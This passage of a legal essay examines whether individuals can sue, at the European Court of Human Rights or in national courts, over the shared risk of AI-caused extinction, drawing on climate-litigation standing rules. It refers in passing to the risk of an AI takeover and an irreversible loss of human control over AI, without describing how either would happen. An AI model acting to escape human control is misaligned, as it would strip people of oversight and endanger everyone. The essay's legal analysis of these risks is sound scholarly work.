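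The word "victim" supports the rule against the *actio popularis*, but not a rule that a victim must be worse off than everyone else. If a ship sinks and all the passengers drown, each of them is a victim. In the surveillance cases, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that every user of a telephone network could be a victim.

The drafters did allow complaints in the general interest, but only by governments. Under what is now Article 33, any state party to the Convention can complain of any breach by another, even if it has suffered no harm itself. In 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands used this power against the military government in Greece, although the victims were Greeks. A European government that thought the United Kingdom was failing to supervise its AI laboratories could do the same, so a case about extinction could be brought to Strasbourg. But governments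 have used this power only a few dozen times, usually over wars or serious political conflicts, and a government that regulates AI lightly has little reason to sue its neighbour for doing the same.

The requirement that claimants stand out from the population appeared in its present form only in 2024, in the Court's climate test. Climate change harms some people more than others, so comparing them can at least identify those who suffer most. The Court had no reason to consider a danger that threatens everyone equally, and it would be a mistake to treat its climate judgment as a decision that nobody should be able to sue over such a danger.

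### Reasons to keep the rule strict

It may be worth accepting that nobody can sue over a risk everyone shares, even if nobody intended that result. If anyone facing a shared danger could sue, judges would have to decide how capable AI systems should be allowed to become, weighing the danger against new medicines, economic growth and the risk that a hostile state builds the same system first. They would hear evidence mainly from the parties and could not easily revise their ruling when a new model appeared a month later. A legislature can consult everyone with an interest, try a rule and change it.

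People would also sue for looser AI regulation, not only for stricter. A patient with an incurable disease could argue that strict regulation was delaying research that might save her life. Her risk of dying from the disease would be far higher than the risk of extinction that other claimants feared, and she might have better evidence of it.

Antonin Scalia, who later wrote the judgment in *Lujan*, gave a democratic argument for strict standing rules in a 1983 article. He argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority, which can protect itself by voting. Extinction risk seems to fit this argument well, because it threatens the whole electorate. If voters tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, it is not obvious why one of them should be able to overrule the others in court.

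This is a serious argument, but it assumes that voters know about the danger and can do something about it. AI companies hold much of the evidence, and they have far more money at stake in the rules than any single voter. People in Europe cannot vote on how California regulates its AI companies. Voters can normally correct a bad policy at the next election, but they could not do so after an irreversible loss of control over AI.

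The Strasbourg Court also has a practical reason to be strict about who counts as a victim. Its 46 judges had about 60,000 applications pending at the end of 2024, many from people who had already suffered torture, unlawful detention or the death of a relative. If extinction risk made victims of all the roughly 700 million people in the Court's jurisdiction, one campaign could produce more applications than the Court receives in a year, as the thousands of standard forms about the French health pass suggest.

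Yet the Court can select one application, decide it and deal with the rest in the same way, as it already does with large groups of similar cases. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* cites research that found no extreme increase in cases in countries with broad standing rules for environmental matters. But the ordinary courts in those countries have far more judges than the Strasbourg court, so the finding is only partly reassuring.

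A court that measured absolute exposure would not have to hear every anxious person, because it could require a high personal risk. The German requirement of a coherent account of how the harm would happen would also exclude invented catastrophes. If the threshold were the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, an ordinary UK resident could not use the test to challenge road safety policy, because only about 1 in 40,000 people in the country dies on the roads each year.

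But a numerical limit would not keep judges out of politics. They would have to choose between the specialists' estimate and the superforecasters', and that choice could decide the case. The concern about separation of powers is therefore more persuasive than the one about caseload. Courts can address it later in the case by giving the government a wide choice of measures, as the German and Dutch courts did, instead of refusing to hear anyone.

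### Are there other ways to get a remedy?

Judge Pavli's defence in Verfassungsblog of the strict climate test holds only "as long as alternative avenues of redress remain viable". The Court has not extended standing for associations to AI cases, so someone who fears an AI catastrophe would have to find a remedy elsewhere.

Whether she can do so depends heavily on where she lives. In Germany she could complain in her own name, and in the Netherlands a suitable organisation could sue for her. Both would have to prove much more about the danger than climate claimants did, but neither would lose merely because everyone shares it.

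In the United Kingdom, which has some of Europe's most important AI laboratories, her position is worse. The Human Rights Act lets a person rely on Convention rights in court only if the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg would consider her a victim. She might still ask a judge to review whether the government had acted lawfully under ordinary British law, which has more generous rules on who can bring a case. But if Parliament had passed no law on the most advanced AI systems, there might be little law that the government could have broken.

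National courts are also adopting the strict test when they don't have to. *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism* reports that *KlimaSeniorinnen* was the central argument for denying standing to individuals in *Aurora* (2025), in which about 600 young people had sued Sweden over its climate policy. The Hague court cited the same judgment when it turned away the eight claimants from Bonaire. This weakens Pavli's justification, because the Strasbourg Court's strictness is easier to defend if national courts are more open, and these courts are citing Strasbourg as a reason to be strict themselves. The claimants from Bonaire still had Greenpeace to represent them, but if a court refused individuals in an AI case and also held that associations may sue only about the climate, nobody could sue.

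More specific claims are only a partial substitute. A dialysis patient can ask for a safer hospital, and a consumer organisation can ask a court to enforce the AI Act against a company that breaks it. Neither could argue that the state must do more about the risk of losing control of AI than its existing laws require. Elections and parliamentary inquiries might lead the state to do more, but they give an individual no remedy if the majority accepts the risk.

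A legal route must also produce a decision in time. The Swiss women first petitioned their government in 2016 and won in Strasbourg in 2024. Urgenda's lawsuit lasted six years, and the first of the *Neubauer* complainants waited more than two years for a ruling. Those delays were tolerable because warming is gradual and a late judgment can still reduce the damage. If Christiano is right that the risk of an AI takeover is high within three years, an eight-year procedure is too slow to be a remedy. Even the more open national courts would help only if they were willing to rule before a full trial, as the German judges were prepared to do in the collider case.
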